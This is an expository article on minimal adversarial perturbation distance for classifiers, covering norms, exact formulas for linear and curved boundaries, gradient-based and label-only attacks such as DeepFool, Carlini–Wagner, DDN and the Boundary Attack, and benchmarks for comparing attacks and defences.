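# Minimal adversarial perturbation distance: measuring how far a classifier's decision boundary lies from its data

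## What the distance is and when it can be calculated exactly

A classifier is a function that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and everything else. The minimal adversarial perturbation distance of an input is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier get that input wrong. Computing it for many inputs shows how close the border between categories is to the data. Interest in this distance grew after 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too slight for people to notice could make an accurate image network misclassify a picture. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example.

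Most classifiers compute a score for each class (a logit, in neural networks) and answer with the class whose score is highest. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two scores tie, so a tiny change to the input can change the answer.

An input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and a perturbation δ is a second list added to it entry by entry. The size of δ depends on the norm, the rule for measuring it. For δ = (0, −3, 4), the L0 size is 2, the number of altered entries. The L1 size is 7, the sum of the absolute changes. The L2 size is 5, the Euclidean length, and the L-infinity size is 4, the largest absolute change. (L0 is commonly called a norm, although it fails one of the requirements.) L0 suits an attacker who can change a few pixels by any amount, and L-infinity suits one who can change every pixel by a barely visible amount.

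With a norm fixed, the distance is

d(x) = min ‖δ‖, over all δ for which the answer at x + δ is not the correct class.

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) use this definition in *MMA Training* and call d(x) the margin; others call it the input-space margin. An input that the classifier already gets wrong needs no change, so its distance is zero. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) instead measure the smallest change that flips the predicted class, whether or not the prediction was right. They treat the two-class case, where the definitions agree on every correctly classified input. Both papers count an exact tie as a changed answer, so the smallest change ends on the boundary itself.

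d(x) is a distance between inputs, so it differs from the logit margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Both are zero on the boundary. Doubling every score doubles the logit margin but leaves d(x) unchanged, because the same class still has the highest score at every input and the boundary does not move.

### A straight boundary

For a linear classifier with two classes, the difference between the two scores is w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. The sign of this difference determines the predicted class. The boundary is where the difference is zero, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more, so d(x) has an exact formula.

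Chan (2020), in *Min-Distance Attacks*, derives it for L2 and L-infinity, and the L-infinity argument carries over to the other norms. To reach the boundary, a perturbation must cancel the current score difference, so w·δ = −(w·x + b). Hölder's inequality limits how much a perturbation of given size can achieve: |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1. Rearranged, this gives ‖δ‖_p ≥ |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q, so nothing smaller can work. It remains to find a perturbation of exactly that size that does work, and one always exists. Hence

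d(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q.

The norm with index q is the dual of the one that measures the perturbation. L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L-infinity are duals of each other. The dual appears because an attacker distributes a perturbation of limited size in the most effective way. Under L-infinity, every entry can change by the full limit, so the absolute values of all the weights add up. Under L1, the entries share the limit, so the attacker does best by changing only the entry with the largest absolute weight.

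Take w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4). The score difference is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20.

| Norm of the change | Divide 20 by | Distance | Boundary point reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4, the largest weight | 5 | (3, −1) |
| L2 | 5, the length of w | 4 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| L-infinity | 7, the sum of the weights | 20/7 ≈ 2.86 | (1/7, 8/7) |

The L0 distance is 1, since changing the second entry alone is enough. These values are correct only if any list of numbers is a valid input. Some inputs have limits. Pixels, for example, cannot be darker than black. If the entries here could not go below zero, the point (3, −1) would not be allowed, and the L1 distance would rise to 5⅓ and the L0 distance to 2. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) include such limits in the definition of the distance.

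With more than two classes, the attacker can aim for any rival class, so d(x) is the distance to the nearest boundary. For a linear classifier, the boundary with rival class j is a hyperplane. Its distance from x is the correct class's logit lead over j divided by the dual norm of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. Suppose the correct class leads A by 2 and B by 3, and the weight differences have dual norms 1 and 3. Then A's boundary is 2 away and B's is 1 away, so d(x) is 1. The logit margin is 2 because it measures the lead over the runner-up, A, even though B's boundary is closer.

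Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, apply this formula to the last layer of a deep network, which is linear in the features that the earlier layers compute. If all the weight differences have the same size, the logit margin is proportional to the distance in feature space. Distance in feature space is not distance between images, so they checked how well the logit margin tracks the estimated input distance. On networks trained for robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, the rank correlation between the two reached 0.86. It was much weaker for two networks, one trained with the method of Ding and colleagues and the other with the method from *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023). Both methods train the input distance directly. The logit margin can therefore be a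 quick way to separate fragile inputs from sturdy ones, but only for a network on which someone has checked the correlation.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) treats the distance to the boundary as proportional to the largest score. This may hold for some trained networks, but it cannot hold in general, because adding the same number to every score changes the largest score without changing the boundary or the logit margin.

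### A curved boundary

Now let the score difference be g(x) = 1 − x₁²/4 − x₂², whose sign determines the label. The boundary is an ellipse that extends 2 from the centre horizontally and 1 vertically. The point (1.2, 0) lies inside the ellipse and has g = 0.64.

The L2 distance takes a few lines. On the ellipse, x₂² = 1 − x₁²/4, so the squared distance from (1.2, 0) to a boundary point is

(x₁ − 1.2)² + 1 − x₁²/4 = 0.75 (x₁ − 1.6)² + 0.52.

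The square cannot be negative, so the minimum is 0.52, at x₁ = 1.6. The two nearest points are (1.6, 0.6) and (1.6, −0.6), and d(x) = √0.52 ≈ 0.721.

Unlike with the straight line, the direction in which the score falls fastest does not always lead to the nearest boundary point in this example. At (1.2, 0), that direction is straight to the right and reaches the boundary at (2, 0), a distance of 0.8. This is about 11% further than necessary, because the nearest boundary points lie on either side of this path. As the starting point moves right along the axis, (2, 0) becomes the closest boundary point at x₁ = 1.5. From (1.7, 0), for example, it is 0.3 away.

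With a curved boundary, the ratios between the L1, L2 and L-infinity distances can also vary from input to input. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) shows that for a linear classifier these ratios are the same at every input, so changing the norm only rescales the distances. On the ellipse, the L-infinity distance is 89% of the L2 distance at the centre and 71% of it at (1.2, 0). The paper gives a starker example, a parabola with a set of points that are all at L2 distance 1 but at various distances in the other two norms. The order of the three distances stays the same, because no change is larger in L-infinity than in L2, or in L2 than in L1. In n dimensions, the L2 distance can be up to √n times the L-infinity distance, which is about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072 numbers.

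### Why a deep network has no such formula

A deep network passes its input through many layers, each a linear map followed by a simple nonlinear function. The most common such function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions where no unit switches between zero and positive. Within each region, the scores are linear in the input, so the formula for a straight boundary applies. But the nearest boundary point may lie many regions away, the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of units, and no known formula covers them all at once.

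There are reasons to think that no fast general method exists either. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking a ReLU network's robustness is NP-complete, which puts it in a large family of problems with no known efficient algorithm. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) showed that even approximating the distance is hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound on the L1 distance within a factor of roughly ln n of the true value, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that factor is about 9. P ≠ NP is still a conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports November 2026 proofs of its algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, but not of P ≠ NP itself.

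These theorems describe the worst case, and a particular network may be easier. In practice, the early exact methods were slow. Weng and colleagues note that Reluplex, a solver for ReLU networks, could take a few hours on a single data point for a network with 5 inputs and 300 hidden neurons.

In *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026) approach the same difficulty by studying networks whose scores are polynomials, like g. They count the points on the boundary where the distance is stationary, since the nearest point must be among them. A typical ellipse or hyperbola in the plane has four. For (1.2, 0), these are the two nearest points together with (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and one only has to compare them. A network with four inputs and one hidden layer of four units with cubic activations has 45. For 784 inputs (a 28 × 28 image) and 784 hidden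 units, the same formula gives about 3 × 10²³⁶. Most of these solutions have complex coordinates and so correspond to no real input, but their exact method has to compute them all. The count depends strongly on the architecture, and with quadratic activations it falls to 1,568.

### From single points to a statement about data

Each distance describes a single input, so researchers describe a classifier by computing distances for a sample of inputs and summarising them. The minimum depends on a single point and can fall but never rise as the sample grows. A support vector machine, a classic linear method, maximises this minimum over its training points. The median is steadier, but two classifiers can have the same median even if one has many more inputs very close to the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues use the average.

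Accuracy does not determine any of these. Fawzi and colleagues construct a task in which one class of images contains a vertical line and the other a horizontal line, with a tiny constant a added to every pixel in the first class and subtracted in the second. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels labels every image correctly by using only this difference in brightness, not the direction of the lines. In a four-pixel version with a = 0.05, every image is an L2 distance of 0.1 from the decision boundary, although the images have length about 1.5.

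The fullest summary of the distances is the robustness–perturbation curve. For each perturbation size ε, it gives the robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs with d(x) > ε. These inputs stay correctly classified under every perturbation up to size ε. The curve starts at the ordinary accuracy, because misclassified inputs have distance zero, and never rises as ε grows. It crosses one half at the median distance, and the area under it is the mean distance.

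Many papers report one point on this curve. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences and found that 12 gave results for a single ε. They then attacked five CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, trained in different ways. Their error rates translate into these robust accuracies in L-infinity, where 1/255 is one step of pixel brightness:

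| Training | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training, which trains on inputs perturbed to raise the loss, ranks first at ε = 1/255 but is the worst of the four robust methods at 8/255. Its median distance and that of the robust loss both lie between 1/255 and 4/255, and the two networks differ in the tail of inputs far from the boundary. The ranking of newer models also depends on ε. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε in L2 across 20 CIFAR-10 defences, 17 moved by at least five places. Changing the norm had as large an effect. The defence that ranked first in L-infinity over the whole curve fell in the bottom half under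 each of the other three norms.

It also matters whether the distances are measured at training points or test points. Training fits the boundary to the training points, so distances there can be large simply because the procedure pushed the boundary away from those particular inputs. These distances are useful for studying how training shapes the boundary. Only test points, which played no part in the fitting, can be used to estimate how many unseen inputs a change of size ε would cause the classifier to label differently, so distances at test points are the relevant ones when deciding whether to deploy it.

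### What a success proves and what a failure does not

Nobody can calculate d(x) exactly for a large network, so almost every published figure is a bound or an estimate. Upper and lower bounds need very different evidence. One example is enough to prove an upper bound. The point (2, 0) lies on the ellipse, so the distance from (1.2, 0) is at most 0.8, however that point was found. Attack algorithms search for such examples, and each one they find proves an upper bound on d(x).

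A lower bound on d(x) means that no perturbation smaller than the bound changes the classifier's label. Trying a million perturbations of size 0.7 at (1.2, 0) without changing the label would not prove that d(x) exceeds 0.7, because an untried one might succeed. The completed square does prove it, because it covers every point on the boundary. For networks, such proofs are called certificates. A distance estimated without a successful perturbation or a proof, such as a guess from a logit margin, may be close to the true value, but it is not a guaranteed upper or lower bound.

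An attack can miss the nearest adversarial example but cannot find one nearer than it is, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one, and further search can only lower it. Scionis and colleagues use this to save computation. They reject a new defence if its curve after a quick attack already lies below an established defence's curve after a much more intensive one, because more attacks could only lower the new defence's curve. This is sensible for a leaderboard, but it doesn't prove that the new defence has smaller true distances, because the established defence's curve is also an upper bound and a better attack might bring it below the other.

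## Estimating the distance with gradients

Random changes are a poor way to look for nearby adversarial examples. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, but the classifier still labeled 51% of them correctly. Perturbations designed to fool the classifier were about sixteen times weaker and made it fail every time.

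The direction in which to move the input comes from the gradient, which lists how fast a score changes as each entry of the input changes. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute it with one backward pass through the layers, which takes about as much computation as running the network.

Gradient-based attacks are of two kinds. A fixed-budget attack looks for any successful perturbation of size at most ε, while a minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest successful perturbation. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann et al., 2018) explains that the fixed-budget problem is easier because the attack can shrink a perturbation that grows too large, whereas no equally simple operation moves an input to the nearest point that the network misclassifies. But a fixed-budget attack gives only one point on the robustness–perturbation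 curve. One run of a minimum-norm attack gives a distance for every input on which it succeeds, and so an estimate of the whole curve.

### Treating the boundary as straight

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies the formula for a straight boundary repeatedly. At the current point, it replaces each score by its tangent (the linear function with the same value and gradient), finds the nearest of the resulting straight boundaries and moves to it. If the label has not changed, it repeats these steps from the new point. Finally, it stretches the total perturbation by 2% to make sure the point crosses the classifier's boundary.

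On the ellipse from the previous section, where g(x) = 1 − x₁²/4 − x₂², DeepFool takes one step from (1.2, 0). There g is 0.64 and its gradient is (−0.6, 0), so the tangent reaches zero at a distance of 0.64/0.6 ≈ 1.067. DeepFool moves to (2.267, 0), where the label has changed, and stops. The step overshoots because g steepens along the way and reaches zero before the tangent does. Bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval between a point with the old label and a point with the new one, reduces the distance to 0.8, still above the true distance of 0.721.

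The overshoot is easy to trim with a few extra evaluations, but trimming doesn't correct the direction. Every point on that line closer than 0.8 still has the correct label, so searching along it can't find an adversarial perturbation smaller than 0.8.

The fast gradient sign method gives a quick upper bound on the distance to the boundary, which is sometimes enough even though it is crude. The method changes every entry of the input by the same amount, in the direction that raises the loss. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses it to get such a bound. DeepFool usually gives a much tighter bound. In experiments by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, its average perturbation was about a fifth of the size of the fast gradient sign method's. They also state that DeepFool is greedy and might not find the smallest perturbation.

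The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) addresses both errors. Croce and Hein (2020) argue in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that DeepFool goes too far because it ignores the original input after the first step. Like DeepFool, FAB starts with a linear approximation of the boundary at the current point. It then finds the point on this approximation nearest to the current point and the one nearest to the original input, and moves to a weighted average of the two, plus a small overshoot. If the label changes, FAB moves a tenth of the way back towards the original input and continues from there. It finishes with a short search along the line to the original input.

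From (1.2, 0), FAB's first run stays on the horizontal axis, because the gradient there has no vertical part, and it also ends at a distance of 0.8. FAB fixes this with a random restart. It picks a new starting point whose distance from the original input is half the best found so far, or 0.4. Suppose it picks (1.2, 0.4). The point on the new tangent line nearest to the restart is (1.488, 0.784), and the one nearest to the original input is (1.68, 0.64). Both are outside the ellipse. Moving them back towards (1.2, 0) until they reach the ellipse gives distances of 0.732 and 0.722, and the second is almost the true value. FAB's step lands between the two points, and later steps can improve on it.

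### Trading size against error

The oldest of these methods works differently. Szegedy and colleagues chose a target class and minimised

c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, target),

where the loss is small when the network gives the target class. They repeated this for different values of the constant c, looking for the smallest perturbation that succeeded. To estimate d(x), one has to run the search for every wrong class and keep the best result. The method would be exact if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), but the loss of a neural network generally is not.

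Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept the idea and changed the loss. They compared seven loss functions and found that the best gave perturbations about three times smaller than the worst, which was cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Cross-entropy is almost flat around a confidently classified image and steep near the boundary. In their measurements, the average gradient differed by a factor of about half a million between the two places, so no single c suits the whole journey. The logit margin changes much more evenly. For an attack that accepts any wrong class, their approach amounts to minimising

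‖δ‖² + c · max(logit margin at x + δ, 0).

The second term disappears once the input reaches the boundary, so there is no reward for going further.

The ellipse shows what c does, with g as the logit margin. If c is below 1, the minimum lies inside the ellipse, and the attack fails. If c is above 1, the minimum is at (1.6, 0.6) and (1.6, −0.6), exactly the two nearest boundary points. The threshold depends on the scale of the scores. If every score were twice as large, it would be ½, although the boundary would be in the same place. (FAB doesn't have this problem, since Croce and Hein prove that rescaling the scores leaves its output unchanged.)

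In a real network, the right c also differs from image to image, so Carlini and Wagner search for it. When they compared loss functions, they tried 20 values of c per attack and ran 10,000 gradient steps for each value. They also start from several random points near the image, since gradient descent can get stuck in a poor local minimum.

Carlini and Wagner's L2 perturbations averaged 1.36 on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, against 2.11 for DeepFool. The gap was proportionally wider on CIFAR-10, at 0.17 against 0.85. Some of it may come from the code, since Carlini and Wagner reimplemented DeepFool themselves. When Rony and colleagues used another implementation on a CIFAR-10 network of the same design, DeepFool averaged 0.18 and the Carlini–Wagner attack 0.15. On Inception v3, a network for the large photograph collection ImageNet, the two comparisons ranked the attacks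 differently. Carlini and Wagner measured 0.32 for their attack and 0.91 for DeepFool, while Rony and colleagues measured 0.47 for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.38 for DeepFool.

### Adjusting the radius during the search

The search over c is slow. When Rony and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST, the best constant ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across images, a factor of about 65,000. Their own attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), does without the constant. It keeps the perturbation at a set length, the radius, and adjusts that length as it goes:

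1. Take a step along the gradient to raise the loss.
2. If the input before the step was already misclassified, shrink the radius by 5%. Otherwise, enlarge it by 5%.
3. Rescale the perturbation to the new radius and bring any pixel outside the valid range back into it.

DDN uses the gradient to set the perturbation's direction and the predicted label to set its length. Near the boundary, the length rises and falls while the direction keeps improving, and DDN returns the smallest successful perturbation it found. For 1,000 ImageNet images, 300 iterations took about half an hour and gave a mean distance of 0.37, while the Carlini–Wagner attack took over 35 hours and gave 0.47.

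DDN works only in L2. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor et al., 2021) extends the idea to L0, L1 and L-infinity. Its attack, FMN, lets the perturbation be shorter than the radius, which helps most in the sparse norms, where constant rescaling interferes with the search. Until its first success, FMN sets the radius as if the boundary were straight, adding to the perturbation's current size the logit margin divided by the dual norm of the margin's gradient. On the ellipse, this gives 1.067, the same as DeepFool's first step. From then on, FMN shrinks the radius after each success and enlarges it slightly after each failure, by percentages that fall as the run goes on. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) tunes the loss and the way FMN takes its gradient steps but keeps the same radius rule.

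APGDmin, a 2026 attack by Scionis and colleagues, adds a similar rule to APGD, one of the strongest fixed-budget attacks. At set checkpoints, APGDmin can halve its step size and return to the best adversarial example it has found so far.

The choice of attack can change the result a great deal. Rony and colleagues attacked two MNIST networks, one that Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained and one that they had trained themselves on DDN's adversarial examples:

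| Attack | Madry network: median L2 distance | Accuracy at ε = 1.5 | DDN-trained network: median L2 distance | Accuracy at ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 5.29 | 93.1% | 4.18 | 92.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 2.11 | 73.0% | 2.61 | 88.0% |
| DDN | 1.90 | 69.9% | 2.58 | 87.6% |
| Best of the three for each image | 1.83 | 67.3% | 2.55 | 87.2% |

The boundaries are the same in every row, but DeepFool's median for the Madry network is nearly three times the smallest one, and DeepFool ranks the two networks in the opposite order from the other attacks. The order is reversed because DeepFool's upper bound is much looser for one network than for the other, whereas a bound equally loose for both would have preserved it.

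The value in the last row is also lower than any single attack's. Each attack found the smallest perturbation for some of the images, so taking the best result for each image gives a tighter bound than using the best single attack for all of them.

### Scoring an attack against a pool

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) uses this observation to score attacks. It tests 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, giving each the same maximum number of queries, where a query is one forward or backward pass. It limits queries rather than iterations because some attacks use several passes per iteration. It also records the best adversarial example that an attack finds, since many implementations return only the last one. Different implementations of the same attack gave noticeably different results, and the code of some attacks contained a total of five programming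 errors.

The best distance found for each input by any attack in the pool forms the attack frontier. An attack's score measures how close its robustness–perturbation curve comes to the frontier's curve. Scionis and colleagues call this score the Attack Optimality Index (AOI):

AOI = (A₀ε_min − area under the attack's curve) / (A₀ε_min − area under the frontier's curve).

Here A₀ is the ordinary accuracy and ε_min is the smallest perturbation size at which the frontier's robust accuracy reaches zero. Both areas cover sizes from 0 to ε_min. An attack that never succeeds within that range scores 0, and one that matches the frontier everywhere scores 1.

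Suppose attack A finds distances of 1, 3 and 4 for three correctly classified inputs, and attack B finds 2, 2 and 4 for the same inputs. The frontier is then 1, 2 and 4, and ε_min is 4. The area under each curve is the mean distance, which is 8/3 for either attack and 7/3 for the frontier, so each attack scores (4 − 8/3)/(4 − 7/3) = 0.8. Running both attacks and keeping the smaller distance for each input gives a score of 1.

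Suppose we add a third attack to the pool, and it finds distances of 1, 1 and 4. The frontier's mean falls to 2, and the scores of A and B fall to 0.67, although neither attack has changed. The AOI measures how far an attack is from the best known result, whose own distance from d(x) remains unknown.

### Choosing a team of attacks

Running a whole pool of attacks on every new model takes a lot of computation, so Scionis and colleagues looked for small ensembles of attacks that come close to the frontier with a fixed amount of computation. They used 30 models trained to resist attacks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 inputs for each model and norm. Their pool had seven minimum-norm attacks, including DDN, FMN and APGDmin, though not every attack works in every norm. Each attack could run for up to 1,000 queries from the original input. Most could also restart from five random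 points, and all could target each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn.

A greedy procedure built the ensembles using 17 of the models. Starting from an empty ensemble, it repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack would raise the average AOI most per extra query. This produced ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per input. Each contains the previous one, so a user can start with the smallest and extend the run later. In L1 and L-infinity, random restarts take more than 70% of the 12,000 queries. This fits the ellipse example, where past a certain point trying a new direction helps more than refining an old one.

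They then tested the ensembles on the 13 models that the procedure had not used. The average AOI on these differed by less than 0.4 percentage points from the average on the 17 models it had used, so the ensembles' performance was not specific to those 17.

Scionis and colleagues compared against AutoAttack, the standard ensemble of four fixed-budget evaluations, one of which uses FAB. Each AutoAttack run gives robust accuracy at one ε, so to get a curve they ran it at ten values of ε per model and joined the points with straight lines. They also compared robust accuracy at the reference ε customary for each dataset and norm.

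| Norm | Mean AOI, 4,000 queries | Mean AOI, 12,000 queries | Models (of 13) where the 12,000-query ensemble matches or beats AutoAttack: whole curve | The same, at the reference ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 | 10 |
| L2 | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 | 13 |
| L-infinity | 99.3% | 99.6% | 10 | 5 |

AutoAttack has no L0 version. There, the largest ensemble scored between 98.1% and 99.8% on the held-out models.

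In L2, the minimum-norm ensemble improves meaningfully on AutoAttack. For one ImageNet model, AutoAttack left a robust accuracy of 20.3% at ε = 3, and the ensemble lowered it to 15.5%. In L-infinity at the reference ε, AutoAttack was slightly stronger, by 0.2 percentage points on average. It also needed fewer queries at a single ε, with at most 7,006 per input on any held-out model and only about 200 on models that broke easily. AutoAttack is therefore still the better choice for measuring robust accuracy at a single ε in L-infinity. The minimum-norm ensembles are better for computing the whole curve, because AutoAttack has to be rerun at every ε.

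The whole-curve scores slightly favour the ensembles because their attacks, unlike AutoAttack's, come from the pool that defines the frontier. In addition, only AutoAttack's curve is drawn by joining ten points with straight lines, which adds an error. The comparison at the reference ε avoids both problems because it just counts the inputs that each method breaks.

### What happens to the ranking of defences

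Comparing models at the reference ε can be misleading because their ranking changes with ε, as the previous section showed. For example, one CIFAR-10 defence was adversarially trained in L-infinity, and another in L1, L2 and L-infinity together. At the L2 reference of 0.5, the first has a robust accuracy of 70.3% and the second 58.9%, but the second leads at larger perturbation sizes. Two ImageNet defences also swap order in L-infinity beyond the reference of 4/255. Across ten perturbation sizes, each of the ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the L-infinity ranking.

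Scionis and colleagues propose ranking defences by the whole curve instead. The largest distance measured for each input on any of the defences forms the defence frontier. A model's Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the area under its curve divided by the area under the frontier. The two CIFAR-10 defences score 59.5% and 60.4%, so the one that leads by eleven points at the reference ranks slightly lower on DOI.

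The DOI avoids the choice of ε, but it gives equal weight to every perturbation size up to the largest distance on the frontier. Someone who worries only about barely visible changes may therefore have good reason to prefer the defence that leads at 0.5. The index also depends on the other models in the comparison and can rise when the attack gets stronger. The L0 score of the defence trained in three norms rose from 60.8% at 4,000 queries to 64.6% at 12,000. Its measured distances cannot have grown, so the frontier must have shrunk faster than they did. The rankings were fairly stable, with the same order at all three query budgets in six of the eight combinations of dataset and norm.

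### Why agreement among attacks is not a minimum

Several attacks can arrive at the same distance without having found d(x). On the ellipse, DeepFool with bisection, FAB without restarts, DDN and FMN all end up at about 0.8 when started at exactly (1.2, 0). This distance is too high, and they agree on it because they all follow the same gradient along the same axis. In this example, the slightest push off the axis would be enough to find a shorter way. A network can also have true local minima, which are boundary points closer to the input than all their neighbours but not the closest of all. After a small push, an attack returns to such a point. Pintor and colleagues expect FMN to reach only a local optimum, and they warn that most attacks are small variations on one technique and tend to fail together.

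Strong attacks can miss adversarial perturbations that their limits allow. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) ran the L1 version of APGD on an ImageNet model, first with only the usual limit on the total change and then with an additional limit of 4/255 on the change to each entry. Every perturbation that satisfies both limits also satisfies the first, so a perfect search could not succeed more often with the additional limit. Yet the success rate rose from 63.5% to 67.25%, which means that the first search missed an allowed adversarial perturbation for at least 3.75% of the images. Shirian and colleagues attribute such increases to imperfect optimisation, since changing the allowed set also changes the path that the search takes.

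A high AOI does not rule this out. On one held-out ImageNet model, the largest L-infinity ensemble had an AOI of 99.4%, but the model's robust accuracy at 4/255 was 33.1% under the ensemble and 32.2% under AutoAttack. The sample had 1,000 images, so AutoAttack must have broken at least nine that the ensemble did not.

The attack frontier is thus still only an upper bound on d(x). AttackBench describes its best distances as an "empirical lower bound", but this holds only for the attacks in its pool. All seven attacks in the pool of Scionis and colleagues rely on gradients, so a defence that makes gradients useless without moving the boundary (gradient masking) could defeat them all at once, and more queries would not help. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest adding attacks that don't need gradients.

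## Estimating the distance from predicted labels alone

An attack doesn't need gradients, because any input x′ with a wrong label proves that d(x) is at most ‖x′ − x‖. A label-only attack sees only the predicted class for each input it submits to the model, and searches for wrongly labelled inputs closer and closer to x. Each submission counts as one query. Someone attacking a model over the internet can often see only the predicted class. Researchers who have the weights also run label-only attacks, because these still work when a defence has made the gradients useless.

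One wrong label is also enough to locate the boundary by bisection. The label is right at x and wrong at x′, so it must change somewhere on the line between them. For the ellipse from the earlier sections, with x = (1.2, 0), we can start from (1.2, 2), which lies outside. The label is wrong at (1.2, 1) and right at (1.2, 0.5). After five queries, the boundary must lie between heights 0.75 and 0.8125 (the exact value is 0.8). The label at height 0.8125 is wrong, so 0.8125 is a proved upper bound on d(x). If a line crosses the boundary several times, bisection may find one of the farther crossings, but the bound still holds.

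Bisection tightens the bound along one line only. The hard part is choosing the line.

### Why a random direction gives a poor estimate

For a straight boundary whose normal is the unit vector w, the distance from x to the boundary along a unit vector v is d(x)/|v·w|. When the number of dimensions n is large, a random v is almost at right angles to w. The squares of v's entries add up to 1, so a typical entry has size 1/√n, and so does v·w. The boundary is therefore about √n times farther away along a random line than along w. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √n is about 55.

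Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove this scaling for linear classifiers and for curved boundaries that bend little enough. Their guarantee is loose for a single random line. With two classes and a straight boundary, it places the distance between about 0.3 and 33 times √n · d(x) with a probability above 70%. For the same case, a direct calculation gives a median distance of about 1.5√n · d(x), or 82 times d(x) for a CIFAR-10 image, even when the search covers both directions along the line.

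The same paper covers an attacker who picks m random directions and finds the best combination of them. The factor falls to √(n/m), so searching 1% of the dimensions gives a perturbation about 10 times the smallest one. On four image networks, the average ratio stayed within 10% of this prediction for subspaces as small as 1% of the dimensions. Fawzi and colleagues estimated both distances with an attack similar to DeepFool, so both estimates are upper bounds on the true distances. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the theory to other kinds of noise, including sparse noise.

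A random line is a reasonable starting point, but it gives a bound on the distance that is dozens of times too large. Label-only attacks differ mainly in how they improve on this bound.

### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first label-only attack that worked on large image networks. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image of random pixels that the network gets wrong, usually very far from the original. It then repeats two moves:

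1. Step sideways in a random direction, staying at the same distance from the original.
2. Step a little towards the original.

If the label is still wrong, the attack keeps the new point. Otherwise it goes back and tries another direction.

On the ellipse, with the original at (1.2, 0), the point (1.2, 1) has a wrong label and is at distance 1 from the original. A sideways step to (1.8, 0.8) keeps both the distance and the wrong label. Moving a tenth of the way towards the original then leads to (1.74, 0.72), which is still outside the ellipse and is 0.9 from the original. A sideways step in the other direction, to (0.6, 0.8), would land inside the ellipse, so the attack would reject it.

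The attack adapts both step sizes to the shape of the boundary. If the boundary is nearly straight over the length of a sideways step, about half of these steps should keep the wrong label. The attack shortens them when far fewer than half do, and lengthens them when half or more do. It adjusts the inward step in the same way. Close to the best point, little room remains to move inwards, so the inward step shrinks towards zero and the attack stops.

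Brendel and colleagues compared the attack with three that use gradients. They scored each attack by the median squared L2 distance divided by the number of pixel values, shown here in units of 10⁻⁷. The last three columns give results for ImageNet networks.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 250 | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| DeepFool | 58 | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
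| Carlini–Wagner | 75 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Boundary Attack | 56 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

The scores in the table are squared, so the distances differ less than the scores do. On VGG-19, the Boundary Attack's median distance is 24% above DeepFool's and 29% below the Carlini–Wagner attack's. The Carlini–Wagner attack ran with its default settings, which may be why it did worse than DeepFool here, although Carlini and Wagner found the opposite.

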